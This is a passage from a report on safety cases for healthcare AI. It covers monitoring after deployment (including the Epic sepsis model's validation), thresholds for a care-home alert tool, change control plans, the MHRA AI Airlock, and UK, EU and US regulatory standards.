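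Staffing is difficult because a clinical safety officer must be a registered health or care professional. Registered social workers are eligible despite the title, but a small residential home may employ neither a nurse nor a social worker. The consultation asks whether experienced people without registration should be able to qualify, perhaps with extra training or supervision. For small homes, a shared officer and a template hazard log for each common product would probably help more than a new qualification.

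Question 9 is whether the word "clinical" should remain in the standards. There is a good case for replacing it, because a council manager who reads "clinical risk" may reasonably conclude that a false statement in a care assessment is someone else's responsibility. But the word also makes clear that a professional who understands patients has to sign off the risks, and a vaguer term such as "digital risk" could let an IT department take over that job.

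Changing the word would achieve little unless the standards also defined harm more broadly. Under the usual definition, a hazard log can include an unjustified inquiry only as a cause of distress, and lost support only if someone later becomes ill or falls. A social care standard should count losing support, and being separated from family without good reason, as harms in themselves. The hazard log for a note tool would then include the invented suicidal thoughts, even though the social worker deleted them in time.

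## Keeping the case valid after deployment

A safety case describes a tool, its users and its patients as they were when the team collected the evidence. If any of these change, a claim in the case could become false even though nobody has edited the document. The care home may start to admit people straight from hospital, or buy blood pressure cuffs that read slightly lower than the old ones. A new records system may store temperature in a different field, so that the model receives a blank. The company may cut the night shift, or the maker may retrain the model.

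The first three changes are distribution shifts, which a check on the incoming data might reveal. The cut to the night shift weakens a safeguard without changing the data, so monitoring the model would not reveal it.

### The Epic sepsis model

The health records company Epic sells a model that predicts sepsis, which hundreds of US hospitals use. Epic developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

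In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model raised alerts in 843 of them (33%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays overall, so only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Clinicians had given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught, which makes its added value smaller still. Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. If so, the developer's claim depended on tuning, and a hospital's safety case should have listed tuning as a condition and shown that someone had done it.

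The Michigan test showed that a claim can hold at one hospital and fail at another. During the pandemic, the model's behaviour also changed within the same hospitals, although nobody had altered the model. Wong and colleagues counted its alerts at 24 hospitals in early 2020, before and after the hospitals cancelled routine surgery because of COVID-19. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of inpatients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Counting alerts per patient would have revealed this change within days, long before anyone could have worked out how many cases of sepsis the model was missing.

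The first version of the sepsis model used the same coefficients at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The second version, released in November 2022, is a different kind of model that trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 stays in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

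This is a clear improvement, but the same study found that staff received many alerts, few of which were correct, and that results varied greatly between institutions. It recommends that each hospital validate the model locally. Local training makes this more important because every hospital now has its own version, so one hospital's results are only indirect evidence about another's.

### Indicators, thresholds and actions

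The care-home argument already includes a claim that the home and the maker will monitor the tool and respond if its performance falls. To support this claim, the team decides what to measure for each assumption that could stop being true, what level triggers a response, and what the response will be. For three of the assumptions, this might look as follows.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
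|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take readings every morning and evening | Share of readings entered within two hours of the set time, for each home each week | Below 90% | The home returns to manual checks until the figure recovers |
| Residents resemble those in the test | Share of the company's deteriorations that occur in residents with dementia | Above 20% | Homes schedule extra checks for these residents, and the maker tests the tool on more of them |
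| Staff still look in on residents without an alert | Unprompted bedside checks per resident per night, each quarter | 10% below the count before the tool arrived | The manager schedules fixed checks and repeats the simulation of missed cases |

The first threshold is a judgement, but the team can derive the other two from the argument. In the 300-event test, the tool missed 10% of deteriorations in residents with dementia and 3.1% in other residents. At those rates, the overall miss rate would reach the 5% limit if residents with dementia accounted for 28% of deteriorations. A threshold of 20% allows time to respond and leaves a little room for error in the 10% figure, which came from only 40 cases. If the true rate is above about 13%, the tool would already be over its limit when the indicator reached 20%.

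For the third assumption, suppose that staff caught 60% of the tool's misses during the pilot, and that catches fall in proportion to checks. If the number of checks fell by one-sixth, the catch rate would drop to 50%, the minimum needed for the argument to hold, so the company should act before checks fall that far. Somebody also has to make sure that the checks counted were real visits and not boxes ticked at the end of a shift.

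More indicators mean more false triggers. If the company tracked these three in each of its 50 homes, it would have 150 indicators. If each had a 5% chance per quarter of crossing its threshold by luck, an average of seven or eight would do so every quarter with nothing wrong. Managers who investigate these and find nothing may take later triggers less seriously, just as carers do with alerts after many false ones.

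### Misses that nobody records

The indicators above are indirect because the miss rate is hard to measure while the tool is in use. An alert leaves a record, but a miss is found only if somebody notices that a resident has become ill and connects the illness to the missing alert.

Checking a random sample of days without an alert would not work, because only about one in 14,000 contains a missed deterioration. On the figures used earlier, the company has about 714,000 such resident-days a year, and 50 of them contain one. Reviewers would do better to start from events that often follow a deterioration, such as hospital admissions, deaths and calls to an out-of-hours doctor, and check whether there was an alert beforehand. This method still overlooks residents who recovered without outside help.

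A single care home will learn very little from the deteriorations its tool misses. If a home has 20 deteriorations a year and the tool misses 5% of them, it will average one miss a year. But it would have two or more in about a quarter of years even if nothing had changed.

The whole company has about 250 deteriorations a quarter. If it investigated whenever it found 19 or more misses in a quarter, a tool with a true miss rate of 5% would trigger an investigation in about one quarter in 20, and a tool with a rate of 10% would trigger one in about 92% of quarters. A rate of 7.5% would trigger no investigation in about half of all quarters, although it would mean 12 or 13 more uncaught deteriorations a year than a rate of 5%, if staff still caught half of the misses. These figures hold only if reviewers find every miss.

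Incident reports fill only part of the gap. The MHRA (2026) summarised 761 responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Some health professionals did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which people report side effects of medicines, also covers medical devices, including AI. Others said heavy workloads lead staff to under-report incidents in general.

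### When a good alert looks like a false one

A successful alert can prevent the outcome used to judge it. If an alert predicting that a resident will need a clinician leads a carer to notice dehydration early and give fluids, the resident may never become ill enough to need one. The records then show an alert and no deterioration, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose that 1,000 residents would deteriorate in a year without any alerts. The tool raises an alert for 950 of them, and prompt care prevents 300 of those from deteriorating. The records will show 700 deteriorations, of which the tool missed 50, so its miss rate appears to be 7.1% instead of 5%. The apparent miss rate rises further if staff prevent more of the deteriorations that the tool predicts.

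The records can also make the tool look better than it is. An alert may prompt a carer to call a doctor for a resident who would have recovered anyway, and the call then counts as a deterioration that the tool predicted. Some real misses also go unrecorded. If 20 of the 50 misses went unrecorded and nothing else changed, the apparent miss rate would be 3.1%. Because both effects occur at once, the company cannot tell from the raw figures whether the tool has improved or declined.

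Retraining on these records could make the tool worse. The records include many residents who had worrying readings but came to no harm because carers responded, and the model could learn that such readings are safe.

If the carer records the repeated readings and any treatment after each alert, before the outcome is known, a clinician can later judge whether the resident was already deteriorating. When the company extends the tool to new homes, it can also run it there for a few months with the alerts hidden from staff, so that they do not affect outcomes. Normal care should continue during this period, and the company would need to decide in advance what to do if the hidden alerts turned out to be clearly right.

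### Dynamic safety cases

When monitoring shows that something has changed, someone still has to work out which claims it affects. To address this, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed linking the safety argument to data from the system in use in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). They observed that most safety cases are static documents written before a system enters service.

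Their method has four activities: identifying the main sources of uncertainty in the argument, monitoring data related to them, analysing whether the data weaken any claim, and responding by changing the system, its setting or the argument. Software can do part of this through update rules, which pair a condition with an action. In aviation, for example, if air traffic becomes denser than the argument assumed, a rule could remove the part of the argument that depended on that assumption. Another rule could assign an engineer to inspect the evidence whenever confidence in a claim fell below a set level.

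In the care home, a rule might mark the claim about missed deteriorations as unsupported for that home, and send the manager a message, if fewer than 90% of readings are on time. Without such a rule, the unsupported claim could remain in the document until the next annual review.

The dynamic safety case proposed in 2015 is most useful for assumptions that a computer can check. Software can easily detect late readings, but it would flag a smaller night shift as a problem only if someone had connected the rota to the claim about staff. A dynamic case can therefore look current while missing a change that nobody thought to monitor. Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off, because removing a claim from a diagram does not stop the tool from being used. The 2015 paper did not test whether the method makes systems safer.

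### Agreeing changes in advance

Makers also change their tools deliberately. Under device law, a maker must decide whether each change is significant enough to require reassessment. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker agree a range of updates with the regulator or its approved assessor beforehand, then make them without a new assessment each time. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to accept such plans.

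According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), a plan should contain the permitted changes, the conditions for each, the evidence required before and after each change, the acceptance thresholds, version control, a way to return to the old version, and monitoring. The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where the regulator and developers test how the rules apply to real products.

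One of those products was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. Its plan covered changes to prompts, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. The team monitors how often summaries contain hallucinations and how complete they are, and cannot release an update that misses the threshold on either measure. This works well for a safety case because claims about the current version and the next one depend on the same kind of evidence.

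Participants in a February 2026 workshop, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, agreed that a plan cannot cover changes that alter a product's intended purpose or move it into a higher risk class. They also thought a plan should exclude any change whose effects nobody can adequately monitor. They disagreed about whether a plan could cover new groups of patients when the original purpose was as broad as "all patients", though most considered a move from adults to children significant.

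Participants were especially concerned about small changes that add up. Suppose a plan for the care-home tool allowed any update that raised the miss rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Ten such updates could raise the rate from 3% to 6%, even though each one complied with the plan. The plan should compare every version with the originally approved version and the fixed 5% limit, as well as with the previous version.

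Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) had no formal legal basis in Great Britain during the Airlock's second phase. The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The regulations would introduce PCCPs, but only for products that an outside body must approve. This excludes products in the lowest risk class and AI scribes that are not medical devices.

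### What to test again

When something changes, the team should follow the links in the argument from that change up to every claim that depends on it. The kind of technical change is a poor guide to how much evidence the team must repeat. In the Airlock, one question about DeepX AI, a skin cancer tool, was whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming its results. The model would stay the same, but a safety case that relied on clinicians' confirmation would lose one of its main claims. For the care-home tool, following the links might give the following.

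| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model | Tests of misses and false alarms on new cases, including each named group | Tests of alert delivery; staffing records |
| The company lowers the alert threshold | False alarms per shift; staff response times; the miss rate, recalculated from stored scores | The review of labels; the comparison of residents |
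| Homes buy new blood pressure cuffs | Readings from old and new cuffs on the same residents; the miss rate if they differ | Tests of alert delivery |
| The maker redesigns the alert screen | Simulations of what carers do with and without an alert | Tests of the model alone |
| A home has fewer staff at night | Timed drills; the proportion of misses that staff catch | Tests of the software |

Retraining is the most demanding change in the table, because each update must be tested on cases that the developers have not used before. The company's roughly 1,000 deteriorations a year are enough for three tests of 300 cases each. Even those cases may be unsuitable if they come from homes where staff were already acting on alerts. A developer that wants to update its model every month therefore needs data from many more homes, or must make a much weaker claim about each version.

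MHRA notes that a tool may also become less safe if its maker cannot correct it when patients or medical knowledge change. The developers of one participant, the cancer-detection tool PANProfiler, had improved its performance by refining its data and model, without changing its purpose or risk class. They found that current guidance did not make clear whether this was a significant change. Unclear rules could lead a maker to delay a useful correction, or to release a risky one without enough scrutiny.

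### What the AI Airlock found

The Airlock began in spring 2024 with four products. Its pilot found that products on the market need monitoring for changes in performance and for over-reliance by users, according to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products.

Tortus AI tested two safeguards for its AI scribe, first in a controlled environment and then in a shadow run. One removed hallucinated content and worked in both. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the model through its instructions. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the controlled test but made no significant difference in the shadow run, because real users were not trying to manipulate the scribe. A safety case based only on the controlled test would have relied on a safeguard that did little in ordinary use.

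MHRA also reports that, without guardrails, about 39% of real-world notes contained output beyond the product's stated purpose, compared with 20% with guardrails. This is hard to reconcile with the previous finding, unless a different safeguard produced the improvement.

The MHRA concluded that human oversight can weaken over time and should not count as a fixed control. The Tortus scribe achieved a precision of 0.989, and workshop participants expected users to check such a reliable product less carefully. They suggested tracking how long users spend reviewing a draft and how much they edit it. These are weak indicators on their own, since a quick review with no edits could mean either that the GP did not read the draft or that the draft was correct. Planting an occasional error in a simulation would distinguish the two. The MHRA's conclusion agrees with experiments on automation bias, but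 it is based on the participants' expectations, because the Airlock did not measure a decline. The Airlock's "real-world" tests used retrospective or synthetic data and did not affect patients' care.

Choosing a threshold was also hard for other products. Octopath, which looks for cancer on tissue slides, detected about 91% of cases, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week, which its developers attributed to changes in the patients. Chance could also contribute. If there were 50 cancers a week, a tool with a constant sensitivity of 91% would usually detect between 83% and 99% of them. Eye2Gene, a tool for rare inherited eye diseases, has few patients, and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis, so there may be no reliable answer to compare its results with. For DeepX AI, the concern was that good overall results could hide worse performance on some skin tones, and that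 correcting this might make the tool worse for others.

The MHRA's general advice is to base thresholds on clinical importance as well as statistics. With enough data, a trivial change becomes statistically significant, and the care company could easily overlook a change that harms a dozen residents a year if it relied on statistics alone.

Phase 3, which has three years of funding, opened for applications on 6 October 2026. It will test how developers, regulators and healthcare organisations can monitor AI devices and manage changes to them throughout their working life, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Device makers, academics and developers of monitoring methods may apply. The MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November and promised draft guidance on managing changes by the end of December. The guidance may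 matter more than the tests, because participants in the second phase complained most consistently that its lessons had not yet become clear rules.

### How many hospitals monitor their tools

The best count comes from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Both figures could include hospitals that tested a model only once, before switching it on, so they do not show how many hospitals monitor continuously. The survey also predates the rapid spread of AI scribes and other language-model tools.

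The British evidence consists mostly of opinions. In the National Commission's call for evidence, between 61% and 68% of each main group, including industry, disagreed that the current rules on monitoring devices after sale were sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The Commission then recommended continuous monitoring in real use. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says that performance can change once a tool is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the Epic model's behaviour in 2020 supports his claim. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation doubts whether the rules are the main obstacle, and says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor these tools at the scale required.

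## What standards and regulators require

Most rules on medical software require the maker to follow a process, such as finding hazards and reducing the risks, and to keep documents for an assessor to inspect. They do not require anyone to argue that the software is safe. The maker of the care-home tool could satisfy such a rule by filing its hazard log and the report that shows 12 misses in 300 deteriorations. If a rule requires an argument, the maker must also explain why that result and the other documents show that the tool is acceptably safe for the residents who depend on it. England's two clinical risk management standards require an argument from both the makers and the users of health IT, though their legal force is weaker than official web pages suggest.

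### Two safety cases for one tool

In England, the care-home tool needs one safety case from its maker under DCB0129 and another from the care company under DCB0160. Each organisation must run a clinical risk management process, keep a hazard log and appoint a clinical safety officer. The NHS tells developers to assess the clinical risks, provide evidence that they manage those risks effectively, and present the findings to the adopter. It tells adopters to consider how they will deploy and use the product, check that the developer complied with DCB0129, and do their own risk assessment.

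The maker's safety case would cover the miss rate, the quality of the labels and the reliability of alert delivery. The company's would cover staffing, wifi, bedside checks and the proportion of misses that carers catch. A hazard can easily end up covered by neither. For example, the maker might list "carers continue their usual checks" as a control for missed deteriorations. That control exists only if the company requires its staff to do those checks and collects evidence that they do. The company therefore has to confirm that the maker has a safety case and read the assumptions in it.

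DCB0129 takes its definition of a safety case from the defence ministry. The usual NHS template for the clinical safety case report has headings for the system and its intended use, the risk management process, the analysis, evaluation and control of risks, the hazard log, unresolved test issues, a summary safety statement, approvals and version control. It has no separate heading for the argument, so an author could fill in every heading without explaining why the controls are enough. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards* explains that each specification sets requirements and leaves the user to decide how to meet them, so an author may draw the argument in GSN but does not have to.

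In a safety case report, evidence that the team followed the process can be mistaken for an argument that the product is safe. The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), which defines what health and care records should contain, writes safety cases for its record standards. The safety case report in PRSB's *Core Information Standard* has a table of compliance with DCB0129. Its entries for management responsibilities, the clinical safety officer and staff competence each consist of a "Y" and a reference to another section. Such a table helps an auditor check that the team followed the process, but the rest of the report has to give reasons to believe that a nurse who relies on the record will not be misled.

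### Who signs

The clinical safety officer reviews the risks, makes sure they have been managed before the system goes into use, and approves the report. Senior management must provide the resources and authorise the release. In a commercial project, the maker and the care company each have their own report, signed by their own clinical safety officer.

The standards do not require an outside body to approve either report, so the main reviewer usually works for an organisation that wants to sell or use the product. Professional registration offers some protection, because an officer who signs carelessly may have to answer to a professional regulator. But a registered officer may still not know enough statistics to notice that an estimate of 4% has an upper bound of 6.4%.

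National products can receive more scrutiny. The approval page of PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023) lists an assurance committee, a project board, the clinical safety officer and NHS England's Clinical Safety Group. The safety officer approved version 0.2 on 29 September 2023, but the document is version 0.3, and the entry for the NHS England group has no date. The missing date may only mean that the group had not finished its review, and the changes since version 0.2 may have been trivial. For a trained model, though, the approval has to cover the version that staff will use.

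### How binding the standards are

NHS England's web page on the standards says compliance is mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The NHS's advice to developers says a product that cannot meet DCB0129 cannot be placed on the market. But NHS England's supporting information for the current review says organisations with a health or care function must "have regard to" the current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018. In English law, this weaker duty means a body must take the standard seriously and have a good reason for departing from it, but does not have to comply in every case.

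Parliament has since created stronger powers over information standards. Section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022, in force since 7 July 2025, replaced the duty to "have regard to" these standards with a duty to comply with them. On 5 February 2026, section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended their scope to IT providers. These changes do not make the 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 binding, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers. A revised DCB0160 could therefore bind care organisations, and a revised DCB0129 could bind the companies that supply them.

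For now, much of the pressure on suppliers comes from buyers. The NHS tells its organisations not to adopt a product that fails the standards, and it asks for the DCB0129 documents during procurement. A supplier without them will struggle to sell to the NHS, although the law on selling medical devices does not require them. A private care home with no NHS customers or advisers might never be asked for a safety case, even though its residents face the same hazards.

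### The review, and where AI fits in it

NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they concluded that no existing standard could adequately replace DCB0129 and DCB0160. They also considered the current compliance mechanisms insufficient and called for better tracking, clearer consequences for organisations that do not comply, and closer links with inspection.

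All the groups identified important gaps, including in AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and collaboration between organisations. They wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after a system goes live. NHS England accepts that AI, machine learning and voice tools present new risks that current standards do not adequately address.

A public consultation followed, running from 29 June to 11 September 2026 according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. NHS England told respondents that changes to the specifications would probably come from answers to the second part of the questionnaire. But the only question specifically about AI was in the third part, and it asked whether the implementation guidance should cover AI-enabled technology. Respondents could propose AI requirements in the second part only by raising the subject themselves under headings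 such as "missing requirements".

If the revision follows this structure, DCB0129 could become legally binding while its material on AI remained advisory. At least one AI requirement should be binding too. For each serious hazard that depends on a model's errors, a maker should have to state the error rate, its upper confidence bound and the patients it applies to. A clinical safety officer could then compare the bound with the limit, rather than trying to infer the test result from a general category of likelihood. Guidance could explain how to do the calculation.

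Two other questions would affect AI evidence. The first is how organisations should manage old systems that have been used without proper adherence to the standards, with retrospective justification, or "proven in use", as a possible answer. This would suit a system whose failures are obvious, but it would suit the care-home tool badly because its misses can easily go unrecorded. The second is whether safety assessments should include accessibility. NHS England gives the example of pulse oximeters, which must work accurately on all skin tones. The care-home model uses blood oxygen readings, so an oximeter that was less accurate on darker skin could make it miss more deteriorations in residents with darker skin, even if the software treated every reading identically.

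NHS England plans to publish a response that summarises the findings and proposes how to revise the standards. It may release some new guidance and templates sooner. The 2018 versions apply until a revision takes effect. They do not mention upper bounds, retraining or over-reliance on a model.

### UK device law

The alert tool would probably also count as a medical device in the UK, because its maker intends it to predict illness. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 would then apply alongside the clinical risk standards. MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a government reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, explains that manufacturers must meet a list of essential requirements and document evidence that the product meets them for its intended use. These general requirements cover the risk that a model is biased or works badly on new groups of patients.

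The maker of a medical device must keep a file of evidence showing that the device meets each regulatory requirement. An approved body, a private organisation that the MHRA authorises to assess devices, examines the evidence for products in the higher risk classes. Makers of most products in the lowest class declare compliance themselves. In either case, the maker does not have to write an overall argument that connects the evidence to the safety of patients in a particular hospital or home.

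*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* introduced generally stricter duties to monitor devices in use, which apply to devices placed on the market in Great Britain after 16 June 2025. A maker can use the results to update both its DCB0129 safety case and its device file. These two sets of paperwork overlap because the 2018 versions of the clinical standards already include medical devices. The consultation seeks views on whether the standards should continue to include them. At least DCB0160 should, because a device file contains little information about the number of carers on a night shift.

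### The National Commission

In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, several of which would change the evidence available for a safety case.

The best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would go into use under close supervision and tight restrictions, and would receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. HTN reports that the first users would be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI, and that extra risk controls would apply. This could produce evidence about staff as well as software, which tests on past records cannot do.

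A larger supervised stage produces more evidence. If the company started with ten of its 50 homes, they would record about 200 deteriorations in a year. To support the 5% limit with 95% confidence, the tool could miss at most four of them, and a tool with a true miss rate of 3% would have only about a 28% chance of missing so few. Many good tools would therefore reach the end of the year without enough evidence for full authorisation. The regulator would need to decide in advance whether such a tool could continue under supervision, and for how long. Otherwise the provisional stage could become permanent without anyone showing that the tool met its requirement.

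The Commission also wants AI devices to be monitored for as long as they are in use, their performance to be reported more regularly, and the public to be able to search for safety information about a device, including adverse incidents. A care company could use that information to find hazards that had already appeared elsewhere. The number of reported incidents would be harder to interpret, since a device with many reports might be dangerous, widely used, or used by staff who are unusually careful about reporting.

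Under the Commission's model of shared responsibility, manufacturers, care providers, professionals and regulators would each have distinct duties. HTN reports that contracts should state the seller's and buyer's risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden after deployment. For the care-home tool, the maker might promise to report any rise in the miss rate, and the company to keep a senior carer on every shift. Each could then cite the other's promise in its safety case, but would still need evidence that the promise was being kept. The health departments would also provide tools for organisations to assess their own readiness, and a collection of other providers' risk controls. This should help small homes, provided they check that a borrowed control works with their own staff.

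The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the law, and a new approach to classifying devices. Some products that manufacturers themselves now place in the lowest class may need outside scrutiny before use.

On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on regulating AI. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out the first steps for each. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products should count as devices and how to classify them. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that a full roadmap is due by spring 2027 and that the government will "explore"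 staged authorisation.

Acceptance is a commitment to act but does not yet change anyone's legal duties. It also leaves the work split between the MHRA, which is reforming the rules for devices, and NHS England, which is revising the standards that require a safety case. If they do not coordinate, the maker of the alert tool could have to monitor one set of measures for its device file and another for its safety case, and the care company could receive neither in a usable form.

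### What the international standards add

The current edition of ISO 14971 (2019), the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk, identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and continue to collect information after sale. The risk management file must let a reader trace each hazard through its analysis and controls to the residual risk. The manufacturer must also judge whether the overall residual risk is acceptable given the benefits.

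That final judgement resembles the top claim of a safety case, but ISO 14971 does not require the manufacturer to write out its reasoning as a structure of claims that a critic could examine. It also does not require an upper confidence bound on the probability of harm. If the manufacturer cannot estimate that probability, it lists the possible consequences and uses them to decide on controls. This is sensible for a hardware fault that has never occurred, but the manufacturer of an alert tool can usually obtain a bound by testing and has little excuse for omitting it.

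AAMI/BSI 34971, published in 2023 by the American medical instrumentation association AAMI and the British standards body BSI, applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and lists further hazards that a team familiar with ordinary devices might overlook, such as biased or missing data, users who trust the output too much, and models that change as they learn. It is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another method. Its lists would have helped the care-home team find the weakness in its first outline, which omitted the possibility that carers would check less often. ISO has since worked on a technical specification with the same purpose, ISO/TS 24971-2.

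The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, including a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. It covers any kind of system and any property, and does not require a particular notation. It does not specify which hazards a hospital should consider or how good the evidence must be, so a clearly written but unconvincing argument could still conform. Using it with ISO 14971 fills some of the gaps in both standards, because ISO 14971 supplies the hazards and 15026-2 supplies the form of the argument.

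BS 30440, a British standard from 2023, is designed specifically for healthcare AI. It covers a product's conception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring, and lists criteria for which the supplier must provide evidence. A buyer can ask for an independent audit against it. The criteria also give a small care company questions it might not have thought to ask. But even if a supplier meets each criterion, the buyer still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that the product is acceptably safe in its own homes. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

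### Infusion pumps and decision support in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for safety arguments for one type of medical device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 to 2009, including injuries and deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period. The causes included software defects, confusing controls, and mechanical or electrical failures. Many of these problems arose in the design, so the FDA wanted manufacturers to show more clearly how they had dealt with them before a pump went on sale.

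In 2010 the FDA proposed that manufacturers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case, and confirmed this in final guidance in December 2014. A manufacturer might claim that the pump does not deliver a dangerous overdose, break this claim down by the possible causes of an overdose, and support each part with tests of the software, the mechanism and the way nurses enter doses. FDA reviewers read the assurance case as part of the application to sell the pump. This review is more independent than the one DCB0129 requires, because the reviewers work for the regulator. The guidance is only a recommendation, so a manufacturer may show safety in another way, but must still persuade the same reviewers.

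The FDA has not made a similar general recommendation for AI software. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it asked manufacturers to describe the model, the data, the risks and the monitoring plan, and to report performance with confidence intervals and subgroup results. A manufacturer that followed this advice would produce much of the evidence a safety case needs, without having to present it as an argument. The draft is more demanding about statistical uncertainty than England's safety case standards are.

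Some decision-support software does not count as a device in the United States at all. Under a 2016 law, software falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic device.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
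- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors often disagree about the right dose in sepsis, so a tool like the AI Clinician would be unlikely to qualify. The alert for care homes would probably not qualify either, because the exclusion covers software for health professionals and many senior carers have no professional licence.

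The fourth condition, that the professional can review the basis for the advice, is the weakest for a safety case. The maker does not have to measure how often professionals do this, or whether they notice when the advice is wrong. In the intensive care simulation described earlier, doctors had explanations on the screen but looked mostly at the recommendation. A product could meet the legal condition and avoid FDA review without any evidence that its main safeguard works. A hospital that buys such a product should ask for that evidence itself.

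### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation sets general safety and performance requirements and requires manufacturers to document how they meet them. The documentation must include test results and a justification of the chosen solutions. This makes it closer to an argument than a plain collection of records, but the manufacturer can justify each requirement separately without combining the justifications into an overall argument. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa or higher, so a notified body (the EU's equivalent of a UK approved body) must assess it.

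BSI, which also has a notified body, tells manufacturers that for most devices at least three of the general requirements need support from clinical data. One is the requirement to reduce risks from errors in use, which is relevant to carers who misread or ignore an alert. BSI says manufacturers do not have to justify their choice of which requirements need clinical data, although a justification can help the reviewer. A safety case would need that justification as part of its argument.

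The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment and some systems outside device law, such as those that help public authorities decide eligibility for essential benefits and services, and those that classify emergency calls. The last group could include software like Corti's.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, the main duties were to apply to listed uses such as emergency calls from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Medical devices still have to meet existing device law in the meantime.

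The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design each system so that people can oversee it. They must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, so they could not decide after the test that a 4% miss rate was good enough. The Act does not require them to compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound, so 12 misses in 300 (4%) could still appear to meet a limit of 5%.

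The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties match several assumptions behind the claim that carers catch half of the tool's misses, but meeting them does not show that the claim is true. Neither the Act nor device law requires the provider to combine the evidence about the model and its users into one explicit safety argument.

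### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who should follow it | Explicit argument required? | Who reviews it | Numerical uncertainty asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 version 4.2 (2018), under review | Makers of health IT used in the NHS and adult social care in England | Yes, in a clinical safety case report | The maker's clinical safety officer; the adopter checks compliance | No |
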